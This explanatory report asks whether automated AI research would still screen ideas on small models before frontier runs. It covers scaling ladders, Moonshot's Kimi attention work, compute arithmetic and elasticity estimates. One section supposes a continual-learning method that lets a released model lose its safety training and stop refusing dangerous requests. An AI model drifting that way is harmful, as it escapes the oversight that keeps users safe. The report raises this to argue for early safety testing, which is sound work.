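# Whether automated AI research would still test its ideas on small models first

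## The small-scale stage of AI research and why its survival matters

Companies that build large AI models usually try a new idea on small, cheap models before they put it into their biggest one, because training the biggest models is expensive. A model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts through an enormous series of calculations. The amount of calculation is called compute, and engineers count it in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg charts estimates that put the most expensive training runs at hundreds of millions of dollars. Runs like these produce frontier models, the most capable models of their time. Even a rich lab can afford few attempts at this size, called frontier scale, so it uses small runs to screen out bad ideas first.

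An automated researcher is an AI system that proposes ideas, runs experiments and interprets the results with little human help. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's Claude models already match or outperform skilled people at running well-specified experiments. People still choose most of the problems and decide which results to trust.

An automated researcher that also made those choices might keep the small runs, or it might look for improvements directly on the largest models. Even if it kept the small runs, people outside the lab might never hear of them.

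### From a first run to a frontier model

Training has two parts. In pretraining, the first and largest, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of general text. The main measure of progress is the loss, which is the model's prediction error. Post-training comes later and consists of fine-tuning on chosen examples and reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers.

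A researcher with an idea for a new kind of layer first tries it in a tiny model, largely to check whether the code works. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies, who described small experiments as standard practice and said that large runs lose little time to bugs because smaller runs have usually come first.

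If the tiny model looks promising, the new design has to beat the old one in a fair comparison, with the same data and compute. Both designs also need suitable hyperparameters, the settings a researcher chooses before training, such as the learning rate (how much each training step adjusts the model). A win at one size proves little, so the lab repeats the comparison on a scale ladder, a series of runs at increasing sizes, and moves to the next size only if the idea succeeded at the last.

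Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ArchSpace*, set out a public ladder of this kind for changes to model architecture. It has five compute budgets, from 10^18 to 10^20 FLOP, each about three times the one before. In the simplest version, the researcher trains one model at each budget and fits a curve to the five losses:

L(C) = L∞ + α · C^(−γ)

Here C is compute, L∞ is the loss that no amount of compute would remove, and α and γ describe how high the curve starts and how fast it falls. A formula like this is called a scaling law, and comparing the scaling laws for each design shows the researcher whether the new layer's lead grows or shrinks as compute rises. An idea that passes is tested in a model of 1 billion parameters, which trains on about 150 billion tokens and then on 10 billion more in long documents. Wang and colleagues compare runs only at the end of each training stage, because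 the ranking of two designs can reverse while the learning rate is falling.

Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, has published enough for readers to follow one idea most of the way from small models to large ones. The idea concerned attention, the part of a language model that relates each token to the ones before it. Full attention keeps a record of every earlier token, so long texts take a lot of time and computing power to process. Linear attention compresses the earlier tokens into a memory of fixed size, which is faster but can lose detail. Moonshot's variant, Kimi Delta Attention, gives each channel of that memory its own learned rate of forgetting, whereas an earlier design, Gated DeltaNet, had one rate for a whole group of channels.

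For *Kimi Linear*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) tried several mixtures of the new layer with full attention and settled on a three-to-one ratio. They then trained full-attention models at five sizes, searching for the best hyperparameters at each, and used the same settings to train the new mixture. Even without its own tuning, the mixture used compute more efficiently.

The next, much larger comparison used three models that differed only in their attention. Each had 48 billion parameters, with 3 billion active for any one token, and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The new mixture scored 51.0 on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, against 47.2 for full attention. On tests with long texts, it averaged 54.5 against full attention's 52.2. On one coding test, however, it scored 60.2, below the 63.1 of a Gated DeltaNet mixture. The team also trained the new model and the full-attention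 one with the same reinforcement learning on mathematics, and the new one improved faster.

*Inside Kimi Linear*, a second-hand account by the blog Baobao Algorithm Notes, adds that the ladder of model sizes started at about 1 billion active parameters. According to the post, each size had to show benchmark gains before the team moved to the next, and these comparisons laid the groundwork for a future flagship model.

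The flagship, Kimi K3, came out in July 2026. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion of them active, according to *Kimi K3* (2026), so each token takes roughly 35 times as much calculation as in the 48-billion-parameter model. Kimi (2026) reports a compute-equivalent gain of about 2.5 times over the previous flagship, meaning the old design would need about 2.5 times as much compute to match the new one. This gain comes from several changes combined, so the attention layer's share is smaller and unknown. But the layer remained in use in the November successor, K3.1 Pro, which kept all 69 Kimi Delta Attention layers and replaced the other 24 attention layers, according to Raschka (2026) in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*.

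Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, said that researchers ten years ago lacked the compute to test ideas at different sizes, according to the Chinese news site Huanqiu. He said that testing ideas on a ladder of model sizes now allows much more confident conclusions, including about old ideas.

Many ideas fail when they are tried in larger models. *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1-3B* (2026) reports tests of published changes in models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, using a fixed training recipe. Six of the changes failed. One was Attention Residuals, the other main architectural change in Kimi K3, which made all the results worse in a model with 1.2 billion parameters. This shows that a change can fail in a small test even though a frontier lab has gone on to use it. The test doesn't show that Attention Residuals need a large model, because it can't separate the effect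 of size from the effect of the recipe or the type of model. If size were the cause, Attention Residuals would be a compute-dependent improvement, a change that helps large models much more than small ones or doesn't help small ones at all.

### Two meanings of "small"

Here, a "small-scale experiment" is a training run that uses a hundredth or less of frontier-scale compute. Because this threshold is relative to the frontier rather than a fixed amount such as 10^20 FLOP, the amount of compute that counts as small grows every year.

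A training run can be small compared with the largest runs and still be too large for a university group. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, puts the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Labs now disclose little about compute, so newer runs may well have been larger. A hundredth of the Grok 4 run is 5 × 10^24 FLOP. To convert this to chip time, Epoch AI divides by a chip's peak speed, 9.89 × 10^14 operations a second for an Nvidia H100, and by the fraction of that speed achieved in training. If the fraction is 40%, the "small" run takes about 3.5 million chip-hours. A university group with a hundred of these chips would need four years. If it rented them at $2 an hour, it would pay about $7 million for this one run, and a ladder requires many runs.

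On the same assumptions, the top budget of the ArchSpace ladder takes about 70 chip-hours, and the 1-billion-parameter model that follows takes under 700. An academic group could easily run either. The hundredth-of-frontier run takes 50,000 times as much compute as the first and about 5,000 times as much as the second.

Epoch AI finds that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a run with a hundredth of today's frontier compute uses as much as a full frontier run did nearly three years ago. A university that kept its compute fixed at a hundredth of today's frontier would have 1/500 of the frontier's compute after one year and 1/2,500 after two.

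Moonshot's example is more encouraging. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active parameter per token, so each model in the 48-billion-parameter comparison took about 2.5 × 10^22 FLOP to train. That is one twenty-thousandth of the compute used to train Grok 4, or about a week on the hundred chips, though it would take longer in practice because models of this type are hard to run efficiently. So at least one change that reached a near-frontier model had a decisive test that was small in both senses.

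Whether AI research will still be able to test ideas on small models is disputed, and the answer affects how many experiments a lab can run. Whitfill and Wu (2025) illustrate this in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* Suppose a lab has as much compute for research as for its frontier run. It can run one experiment at full size, or a thousand if experiments at a thousandth of the size give reliable answers. Each time the frontier run grows fivefold, the number of experiments the same research compute can support falls to a fifth if they have to stay at a thousandth of the frontier run's size, but doesn't fall if they can stay at a fixed absolute size.

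Whitfill and Wu then used data on four labs between 2014 and 2024 to estimate the elasticity of substitution, σ, between researchers' labour and compute. If σ is above 1, more labour can make up for missing compute; if it is below 1, it eventually can't. They estimated σ at 2.58 when they counted raw compute, but at about −0.1 when they counted the number of near-frontier experiments the compute could buy. The second estimate is statistically no different from zero, and a σ of zero would make extra labour useless without extra experiments. The answer therefore depends on what "small" means, and the data aren't enough to show which version is right. There are only 27 data points, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that research compute was always a third of training compute, which amounts to assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed.

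### Why safety researchers care

A capability mechanism is a new source of capability other than more compute, such as a new architecture or training method. Some mechanisms could undo the training that makes current models behave well. For example, if a new method let a model keep learning from its work after release, a model that refused dangerous requests at first might learn to stop refusing them within a month.

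If the continual learning method worked in small models first, researchers could test its effect on safety training there. They would give a small model the usual safety training, switch on continual learning, let the model work for a while and see whether it still refused harmful requests. If the refusals weakened, researchers could start on a remedy before any frontier model had the mechanism. This safety argument for the small-scale stage assumes that new mechanisms usually appear in small models first.

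Outsiders can already do the technical part for mechanisms that a lab has published. By September 2026, two months after K3's release, *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) had described a rebuilt version of K3's attention pattern in small models, with mechanisms added one at a time. The models run without a computing cluster. The paper studied attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a lot of attention for no useful reason. Tests of behaviour would need a more capable model. A tiny network doesn't refuse requests, so it can't show whether a change weakens refusals, and a safety test would therefore need a model above some minimum size.

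There is serious doubt about what a test on a small model would prove. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) describes real successes with small models, including an accurate forecast for a 67-billion-parameter model from runs that used a thousandth of the compute. But it argues that experiments on small models can never establish by themselves that a result holds at larger scale, and that behaviour which emerges only above a certain size cannot be studied in models below it. Anthropic had a similar problem when its AI agents worked on how a weak model can supervise a stronger one, and their result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. A clean result in a small model is therefore weak reassurance about a large one, but a failure is more useful because researchers at least learn what to look for at larger scale.

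Even granting that small models are informative, the argument needs three things to be true of the small-scale stage.

It has to exist. If the first model with a new mechanism is a frontier model, there is nothing smaller to test.

The small-scale stage also has to last long enough for someone to do safety research. *Kimi Linear* appeared at the end of October 2025 and K3 in July 2026, which gave outsiders almost nine months. Five researchers interviewed by Forethought in March 2024 guessed, with great uncertainty, that full automation might make AI progress 2 to 20 times faster. That would shorten the nine months to between two weeks and four and a half months. The gap may not shrink that much, because a large training run takes time however fast its designers think, but two weeks would be too short for most safety studies.

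The small-scale stage also has to be open to whoever does the testing. A lab's own safety team needs access to the experiments and permission to use them. Outsiders need to know that the mechanism exists and how it works, and they need enough compute to reproduce it. Wang and colleagues complain that the experiments behind most models are inaccessible even when the models are open.

The last two requirements may conflict. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reports that, on the limited data available, AI research could not accelerate explosively through software alone if experiments needed proportionally more compute as frontier runs grew. It also reports that nobody yet knows whether they do. If they don't, outsiders can afford to repeat the experiments, but progress may be fast enough to leave them very little time. If they do, outsiders have more time,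 but fewer of them can afford to repeat the experiments.

### What could become of the small runs

The best case for safety research is that automated researchers keep testing ideas on small models and labs let others see those tests, by publishing the methods or admitting outside testers. Kimi Delta Attention, which human researchers developed, followed roughly this path. Publication would still be of limited use if the informative runs were small only by frontier standards, because outsiders could read about the mechanism but not rebuild it.

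Labs could also keep doing small runs but not disclose them. Their safety staff could still test each mechanism early, provided someone told them about it and management listened to their findings. People outside the lab would first encounter the mechanism in a finished product, perhaps without knowing it was there.

Automated researchers could instead mostly skip the small runs and try changes on the largest models. Secrecy would then hardly matter, because even insiders would have no early, weaker version to study.

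Whether automated research would still start with small models may depend on the kind of research. Testing a new attention layer normally means pretraining a model from scratch, which is a strong reason to start small. But one of Forethought's interviewees remarked that fine-tuning takes quite a small fraction of compute, so a lab could try a new fine-tuning method directly on a finished frontier model.

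Automation could well make small runs more common, at least at first. The main constraint on them is often the time it takes to write the code, and AI systems are removing that constraint. The interviewers also asked how much faster experiments would go in a fully automated lab if AI researchers ran them at smaller scales wherever possible. One researcher said 5% faster, and another said ten times faster.

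## What it costs to test ideas at different sizes

The cost of a training run depends mainly on how many parameters the model has and how many tokens it reads. To predict a token, the computer multiplies each parameter by some other number and adds the result to a running sum, which makes two operations per parameter. Working out how to correct the parameters afterwards takes about four more. Together they give the rule of thumb of six operations per active parameter per token:

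C ≈ 6 · P · D

Here C is compute, P is the number of active parameters and D is the number of training tokens.

Larger models also need more training text. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) recounts how Kaplan and colleagues concluded in 2020 that parameters should grow much faster than data, which led labs to train several early language models on too little text. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues found that the two should grow at the same rate. If they do, compute rises with the square of the model's size, so a model twice as large needs four times the compute.

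Lourie and colleagues calculate that, by this rule, one run with 1 billion parameters takes as much compute as 64 runs with 134 million, 1,024 with 34 million or 65,536 with 4 million. The sizes are rounded powers of two, so the smaller models are 8, 32 and 256 times smaller than the largest, and the run counts are the squares of those numbers. Small models save much less compute if the lab trains every model on the same amount of text. A 34-million-parameter run then takes 1/32 of the compute of the largest run, rather than 1/1,024.

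Because compute grows with the square of model size, a large cut in compute requires a much smaller cut in model size. A run with a hundredth of frontier compute can use a model a tenth of the frontier size, and a run with a thousandth can use one about 1/32 of the frontier size. If the frontier model has a trillion parameters, the model in the smaller run has around 32 billion.

Testing one idea on a ladder of smaller models takes little compute compared with the frontier run at the top. If a lab doubles the model's size at each rung, each run uses a quarter as much compute as the next, so all the runs below the frontier together use a third as much as the frontier run. If the lab instead stops the ladder at a hundredth of the frontier run's compute and goes straight to the frontier from there, the smaller runs together use about 1.3% as much. Skipping them for a single idea therefore saves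 almost no compute, although it could save time.

These calculations leave out tuning, which matters more for small models. Lourie and colleagues trained models of several sizes with randomly chosen hyperparameters. Only 7.9% of the random settings came within 0.1 bits per character (a unit of loss) of the best result at 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. A researcher would need about 37 tries at the smaller size and nine at the larger to have a 95% chance of finding at least one setting that good. The 37 small runs together still use about 250 times less compute than the nine larger ones, but the ratio for single runs is 1,024.

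Most researchers tune far less than this. When Lourie and colleagues used only four settings at each size, they could see no scaling law. With 64 settings the law was visible but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate. They then used the approach to compare two positions for the normalisation layers, which keep the numbers inside a network in a workable range. The comparison took 1,535 runs, but by the square rule it used less compute than five runs at 1 billion parameters. The 256 runs at the largest size, 134 million parameters, used the equivalent of four of those runs.

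### Ten frontier runs to spend

Labs spend most of their research compute on work other than the final runs that produce their released models. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put the final runs' share at 9.6% for OpenAI in 2024. The figures are 12.3% for Z.ai and 22.6% for MiniMax, two smaller Chinese companies that disclosed their compute spending in stock-market filings. The budgets were about $5 billion at OpenAI, $216 million at Z.ai and $141 million at MiniMax.

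The OpenAI estimate involves some guesswork. Epoch AI started from press reports on investor documents, which gave $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research compute "amortized" over several years. Epoch assumed a period of two years, so it counted the research compute as $2 billion. It then estimated the cost of each final run. For GPT-4.5, it based the estimate on a cluster of 40,000 to 100,000 chips running for 90 to 165 days.

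Besides experiments, the other 90% includes generating synthetic training data and training models that the company never released. Denain and Wu also note that they measured spending rather than FLOP. Chips sit idle more often during experiments, while staff fix bugs or wait between runs, so the final runs probably account for a larger share of FLOP than of spending.

The public figures for 2025 are less detailed, and none of the totals below separates experiments from final training runs. OpenAI's projected spending on R&D compute rose to about $9 billion, according to Epoch AI, although GPT-5's final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) says that OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly evenly between R&D and inference (running finished models for users). Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute and $2.7 billion on inference,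 according to Epoch AI's reading of press reports.

If final runs use 10% of a lab's R&D compute, the lab's total R&D compute is about ten times what those runs use. A hypothetical example with a budget of that size shows when small tests are worth running.

A lab with enough compute for ten frontier runs could test ten ideas at full size and keep the best. If the amount each idea would improve the frontier model follows a normal distribution, the best of the ten will be, on average, 1.54 standard deviations above the mean.

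The lab could instead put the budget for nine of the ten runs into 9,000 small ones, each at a thousandth of the cost, and use the tenth to confirm the winner. The best of 9,000 small-scale scores is expected to lie about 3.83 standard deviations above the mean, but small results predict frontier-scale results imperfectly. If the correlation between the two is r, the winner's expected quality at full size is 3.83 times r, which beats the 1.54 expected from the best of ten full-size runs when r is above about 0.40.

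If the lab has only 100 ideas, the best small-scale score averages 2.51, and r has to exceed about 0.61.

Both thresholds are too strict because they assume the lab confirms only one idea, which no sensible lab would do. Screening 100 ideas takes a tenth of the compute of one frontier run, which leaves enough to confirm nine finalists. A lab with more ideas can also do fewer small runs and confirm more finalists. The table gives the expected quality of the best confirmed idea, in standard deviations, for four ways of dividing the same budget.

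| Plan | r = 0.2 | r = 0.4 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test 10 ideas at full size | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Screen 9,000, confirm 1 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 3.1 |
| Screen 5,000, confirm 5 | 1.8 | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| Screen 1,000, confirm 9 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 3.1 |

With nine finalists, screening is better than not screening once r exceeds about 0.02, or about 0.03 if there are only 100 ideas. The threshold is this low because going from ten full-size tests to nine only lowers the expected best from 1.54 to 1.49, so even a very poor small test is worth the compute. Based on compute alone, a lab would drop small runs altogether only if they gave practically no information. With a weak correlation, the lab would mostly just shift more of its budget to finalists.

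### When the small scores mislead

The lab should expect its top-scoring ideas to do less well on the large model than on small ones. With r at 0.4, the top idea out of 9,000 scores 3.83 on small models and about 1.53 on the large one, because the top-scoring idea was usually lucky as well as good.

Some of that luck is measurement noise, which the lab can reduce by testing each idea more carefully. Past a certain point, this helps more than testing extra ideas. Suppose r would be 0.8 if the small runs were noiseless, but half the variation in their scores comes from random starting values and uneven tuning. Then r is actually 0.57, and a single winner out of 9,000 is worth about 2.2 standard deviations. If the lab instead tests a quarter as many ideas, four times each, r rises to 0.72 and the winner is worth about 2.5.

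Thorough tuning could use up the whole budget. If each idea needed 256 runs, each at a thousandth of frontier compute, the 9,000 runs would cover only 35 ideas, and the one-finalist threshold would rise to 0.73. But 256 runs on a model one-sixteenth as large use the same compute as one of those runs, so the lab can tune on the smaller model instead, provided the good settings carry over to the larger one.

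Errors that don't follow a normal distribution can do more damage. Suppose one small run in 1,000 gets a spectacular score for a reason unrelated to the idea, such as test questions that leaked into the training data. A lab with 100 ideas has about a 10% chance of getting one of these flukes. A lab with 9,000 ideas should expect nine, all at the top of its list, and if it confirms only one idea, it will almost certainly pick a fluke. Screening more ideas then makes the outcome worse. Rerunning the top 50 with clean data takes a twentieth of the compute of a frontier run and removes flukes that don't repeat. It doesn't remove ideas that help small models but fail in large ones, so the lab also needs to test at the intermediate sizes of a scale ladder.

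The quality of ideas may not be normally distributed either, which can favour screening. If one idea in 1,000 is a breakthrough, ten direct tests have a 1% chance of including one, while screening 9,000 ideas would cover about nine. But a breakthrough that works only in large models is no more likely to pass the screen than a mediocre idea.

### When research labour becomes cheap

So far this section has treated the ideas as taking no work to produce, which isn't true of human research. If one person needed a week to think up and code each of the 9,000 ideas, the list would take about 180 years of work, so a human team is more likely to have the list of 100.

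Automated researchers could supply more ideas to test, and the lab would then run short of compute. That favours small runs, because they allow the most tests per unit of compute. The supply of AI labour also seems to be growing faster than compute. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its compute capacity grew 2.6-fold. Agents run on some of the same chips that experiments need, so an automated researcher that thinks for longer may leave less compute for testing.

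But having many ideas to test doesn't justify ever smaller tests, because the returns to a longer list fall quickly. If the lab cut the compute for each small run by another factor of ten, it could screen 90,000 ideas instead of 9,000, but the best score would rise only from 3.83 to about 4.36. With a single finalist, the change helps only if r falls by less than about 12%, for example from 0.60 to no lower than 0.53. The models would be about a third of the size, so r could easily fall by more than that.

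Small runs may also become less informative as screening continues. Once the lab has adopted the ideas that stand out at small scale, the remaining ideas score about the same on small models but may differ a good deal on large ones. Among these, r is lower than in the original pool, and a full-size test is more useful. Human researchers might take years to reach that point, while a large automated workforce could reach it much sooner. Cheap labour may therefore lead a lab to favour small runs at first and larger ones later, unless the AI systems keep coming up with new kinds of ideas that small models can test.

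When researchers become more productive, AI progress speeds up by a smaller factor, because R&D needs compute as well as labour. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, guesses that R&D as a whole would go twice as fast if researchers were about 3.5 times as productive.

### Can labour replace experiments?

Economists describe such trade-offs with a production function, a formula for how much output a given mix of inputs yields. The usual one in this debate has a constant elasticity of substitution (CES):

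F = [a · K^ρ + (1 − a) · L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

F is effective research effort, K is research compute, L is research labour and a is the weight of compute. The elasticity, σ, is the percentage by which a cost-minimising lab raises its ratio of compute to labour when compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to labour.

If compute stays fixed, a σ below 1 limits how much additional research effort can speed up progress. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, calculates this limit for different values of σ, assuming equal weights and an unlimited supply of AI researchers. At a σ of 0.5, the speed of progress could at most double. At about 0.7, an estimate for labour and capital in American manufacturing, the limit is about six times the original speed, and at 0.83 it is about 32 times.

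Whitfill and Wu worked out their two conflicting estimates of σ from what labs actually bought. Their labs were OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They took headcounts from a business database and chip prices from cloud rental rates. For wages they used company accounts where these existed, and otherwise job advertisements and salary websites. Then they fitted this equation:

ln(K/H) = constant + σ · ln(w/p)

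H is the number of staff, w is the wage and p is the price of compute. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over the period, and labs responded by raising compute per employee more than proportionally. That gave the estimate of 2.58. Its standard error was 0.34, which rose to 0.66 when Whitfill and Wu allowed for errors in the data.

For the second estimate they replaced compute with the number of near-frontier experiments it can buy:

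E = x · K/T

T is the compute used for training, and x is the factor by which smaller tests reduce the compute needed, which is 1,000 if tests at a thousandth of the size are reliable. Training runs grew faster than compute became cheaper, so the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages, but labs still spent a growing share of their money on compute. In this version, labs behaved as if they couldn't do without the experiments. The estimated elasticity of substitution between compute and labor was −0.10, which is impossible in the model, but the standard error was 0.18, or 0.42 with data errors included.

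Neither estimate is solid. Whitfill and Wu report that their checks all gave qualitatively similar results, but when they changed how they calculated compute prices, the first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, below 1. Using only data from 2020 onwards, they got 1.49 with a standard error of 0.67, which is compatible with a value above or below 1.

The second estimate held up better in the checks, but its very close fit (an R² of 0.98) is partly an artifact. Whitfill and Wu set research compute at a constant third of training compute, so training compute appears on both sides of the second equation. The one-third figure is also hard to reconcile with Denain and Wu's finding that OpenAI spent about nine times as much on other R&D compute as on final runs. Using the wrong ratio wouldn't bias σ if the true ratio were constant, but it probably wasn't, since OpenAI's R&D spending nearly doubled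 in 2025 while the final run for its flagship model shrank.

The most important assumption for the future of small runs is that x stays fixed. Whitfill and Wu note that this would hold if AI systems were no better than people at extrapolating from smaller experiments. But automated researchers would have strong reason to get better at it. If they could get reliable answers from runs that used a tenth of the compute, the lab could run ten times as many useful experiments on the same chips. Labour would then replace compute by making it possible to do more small runs.

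Davidson made a similar point a few months before these estimates appeared. He was answering the objection that a shortage of compute would prevent a software intelligence explosion, a runaway acceleration driven by better algorithms without extra chips. He thought the scarce input was experiments, and that better algorithms reduce the compute each one needs. When training becomes twice as efficient, a lab can run twice as many experiments at the same level of capability.

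This works only if the level of capability can stay the same. If the useful experiments are always those close to the frontier, better algorithms don't help, because the frontier model also becomes more capable, so the experiments must too. Davidson responds that labs may be able to extrapolate from experiments that use smaller and smaller fractions of their compute. He also argues that the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run fell considerably over the past ten years, because training runs grew faster than the total supply of AI compute. If those experiments had been the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed down, and in his view it didn't.

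The historical argument counts strongly against a σ near zero, because fewer experiments would then have meant less progress however many people joined the field. It is weaker against a σ of 0.7, because the number of researchers grew a great deal over the same decade and could have made up for part of the loss. The progress may also have depended on larger runs. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, observe that algorithmic progress has so far depended on continued growth in compute.

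Davidson's best guess puts σ between 0.83 and 1. In that range, he calculates, compute hardly slows progress until research labour has grown about 100,000-fold. He gives a 10–40% chance that better algorithms alone could raise effective training compute by a factor of 100,000 in under a year. Part of his reasoning is that a lab short of compute has several ways to make progress. It could rely on smaller experiments, design better ones or stop unpromising ones early, and it would choose whichever made the best use of its abundant labour. On that view, labs would keep doing small runs because they are among the easiest ways to work around the shortage.

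All these calculations extrapolate their formulas a very long way. Davidson points out that economists typically estimate σ where the ratio of labour to capital varies about twofold, whereas automated research could change it by several orders of magnitude. The growth models behind the debate have the same weakness, because economists designed them for whole economies, where the number of researchers grows by a few per cent a year. The simplest of them put no limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once, so a sudden increase in researchers produces an equally sudden burst of progress, even though experiments would still take days or months. They also count researchers without accounting for how good each one is, yet a lab may gain far more from AI systems that choose better experiments than from a larger number of systems that choose as people do now.

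Newer work hasn't settled how a lab would divide its compute. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) accepts that experimental compute could hold back progress, but leaves its allocation to future research. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that progress would keep accelerating on its own if each one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of AI ability, made AI research at least 15% more productive. They put the increase per point at roughly 9% for the period since coding agents appeared, and think it has been rising. They ask AI companies to publish how much of their R&D spending goes to staff, data, experiments and the AI systems that help with research.

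Those figures would improve the estimates of σ, but they wouldn't show whether large experiments were necessary or just habitual. Controlled trials could come closer to answering that, and Whitfill and Wu say they plan to run some to measure σ. A lab could randomly assign different amounts of compute to teams of automated researchers, let each team choose the size of its experiments, and then test every team's best idea at frontier scale.

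## Predicting large-model results from small models

A small run is worth doing only if its result helps predict what a large run would do. Researchers have two main tools for this. Scaling laws predict the loss of a large model from the losses of smaller ones. Hyperparameter transfer uses a rule to adapt the best settings found on a small model to a large one. An automated researcher could use scaling laws to decide which ideas to test in a bigger run, and hyperparameter transfer to avoid tuning every bigger run from scratch.

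### Fitting a curve to small runs

The most common scaling law treats the loss as the sum of three parts:

L(P, D) = L∞ + A/P^a + B/D^b

P and D are again the numbers of parameters and training tokens. A/P^a is the loss from having too few parameters, and B/D^b is the loss from having too little training text. Both shrink as the model and its training data grow. L∞, the irreducible loss, remains however large they get, because nobody can fully predict text. For example, a sentence that begins "My name is" can continue in thousands of ways. Researchers find A, B, a, b and L∞ by fitting the formula to the losses of real training runs.

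Since training takes about 6·P·D operations, a lab with a fixed compute budget has to choose between a larger model and more text. The loss is lowest when a·A/P^a equals b·B/D^b, where the benefit of a slightly larger model exactly offsets the harm from training it on less text. Substituting the best P and D into the formula gives the simpler law used on the ArchSpace ladder, L(C) = L∞ + α·C^(−γ), where γ is ab/(a + b). If a and b are equal, model and data should grow at the same rate.

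In an invented example of the fit, a lab trains three models with 1, 10 and 100 units of compute and gets losses of 3.70, 3.10 and 2.68. The first tenfold increase in compute lowered the loss by 0.60, and the second lowered it by 0.42, which is 70% as much. Under the law this ratio stays the same, so further tenfold increases should lower the loss by 0.29, 0.21, 0.14 and so on. If they went on forever, these further improvements would add up to 0.98, so L∞ is 2.68 − 0.98 = 1.70. The exponent γ is 0.155, because 10^(−0.155) is 0.70.

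Now suppose the lab tuned the middle model slightly badly and got 3.12 instead of 3.10. The table compares the two fits.

| Compute | Loss, all runs well tuned | Loss, middle run badly tuned |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.70 | 3.70 |
| 10 | 3.10 | 3.12 |
| 100 | 2.68 | 2.68 |
| 1,000 (forecast) | 2.39 | 2.35 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 2.04 | 1.90 |
| No limit (L∞) | 1.70 | 1.30 |

The worse result in the middle leads the lab to forecast a better result for the large model, because the curve now seems to flatten more slowly. An error of 0.02 in one run grows to 0.04 when the lab forecasts ten times beyond its largest run, and to almost 0.14 at a thousand times. Real fits use more runs, which averages out some of the noise, but they have the same weakness.

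### How much tuning the curve needs

Researchers had come to distrust scaling laws from models with fewer than about 100 million parameters. Lourie and colleagues blamed poor tuning. They trained models of seven sizes, from 4 million to 268 million parameters, with randomly chosen settings. They fitted the law to the four smallest sizes, up to 34 million, used the 67- and 134-million models to make decisions during the study, and kept the 268-million models for a final test. They also saved each run at eight points and finished training separately from each one, so a single run gave results for eight amounts of text.

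They still couldn't estimate the law reliably with 16 settings per size, and the estimate became accurate only with 256. This is partly because a small random search can miss the good settings. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, so the chance of trying at least one that good is 28% with four settings, 73% with 16, and over 99% with 64. When the search misses at one size, the lab records too high a loss there, which bends the whole curve, as in the invented example. Even a miss of less than 0.1 can do that, so 64 settings still gave only a rough law.

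Other choices that researchers argue about mattered less. Six ways of counting parameters all gave reasonable laws. Choosing the best settings separately for each amount of text halved the error on the test models, and lowering the learning rate at the end of training cut it by 98%. The law was still recognisable without either change.

Tuning gets easier as models grow because good settings become more common. Lourie and colleagues also estimated the effective number of hyperparameters, roughly the number of independent ways that changing the settings still affects the loss near its best value. They searched over seven settings, apart from the model's shape, but the effective number fell to about one in the larger models.

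The expected error of a search shrinks in proportion to M^(−2/g), where M is the number of tries and g is the effective number of hyperparameters. Halving the error takes 1.4 times as many tries when g is 1 but four times as many when g is 4. Lourie and colleagues used this relationship to work out how a lab should divide a fixed budget between model sizes. In a typical solution, the smallest models get by far the most runs because each run takes so little compute. Sizes near the middle of the range need a less thorough search because they have less influence on the slope. Lourie and colleagues left testing this plan to future work.

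Even with good tuning, the law isn't reliable far beyond the model sizes it was fitted to. It held up at 268 million parameters, eight times the largest size in the fit. But when Lourie and colleagues refitted it to separate samples of runs and extrapolated further, the curves spread apart because the estimates of L∞ varied widely. Comparing two designs far beyond the data mostly means comparing their estimates of L∞, which are poor until the curves begin to flatten.

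The workable range is about tenfold in model size, or about a hundredfold in compute. If the same range applied near the frontier, well-tuned experiments at a hundredth of frontier compute could just about support a forecast. Models with 34 million parameters would be too small, since a model with a trillion parameters is about 30,000 times larger.

### A test with a known answer

Lourie and colleagues tried their approach on a question that had taken the field nearly three years to settle, which was whether to put a transformer's normalisation layers before or after each main step of computation. The original transformer, the design behind today's language models, put them after (post-norm), but most designers now put them before (pre-norm). In 2019, an influential study still found post-norm better for translation between languages with plenty of data.

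The team searched post-norm settings more thoroughly, trying over 500 at both 4 million and 34 million parameters, compared with 128 for pre-norm. They fitted laws at these two sizes and checked them at 134 million. They also examined whether the search had come close to the best settings, whether tuning got easier as models grew, and whether lower loss still went with better test scores.

Post-norm was harder to tune at every size. Good settings became only slightly more common as models grew, and many runs still ended at a worse loss. Pre-norm also had the better scaling law across the tested sizes. Beyond those sizes, the predicted winner depended on how the curves were fitted. Post-norm eventually overtook pre-norm if each design had its own limiting loss, L∞, but pre-norm stayed ahead if both had the same one.

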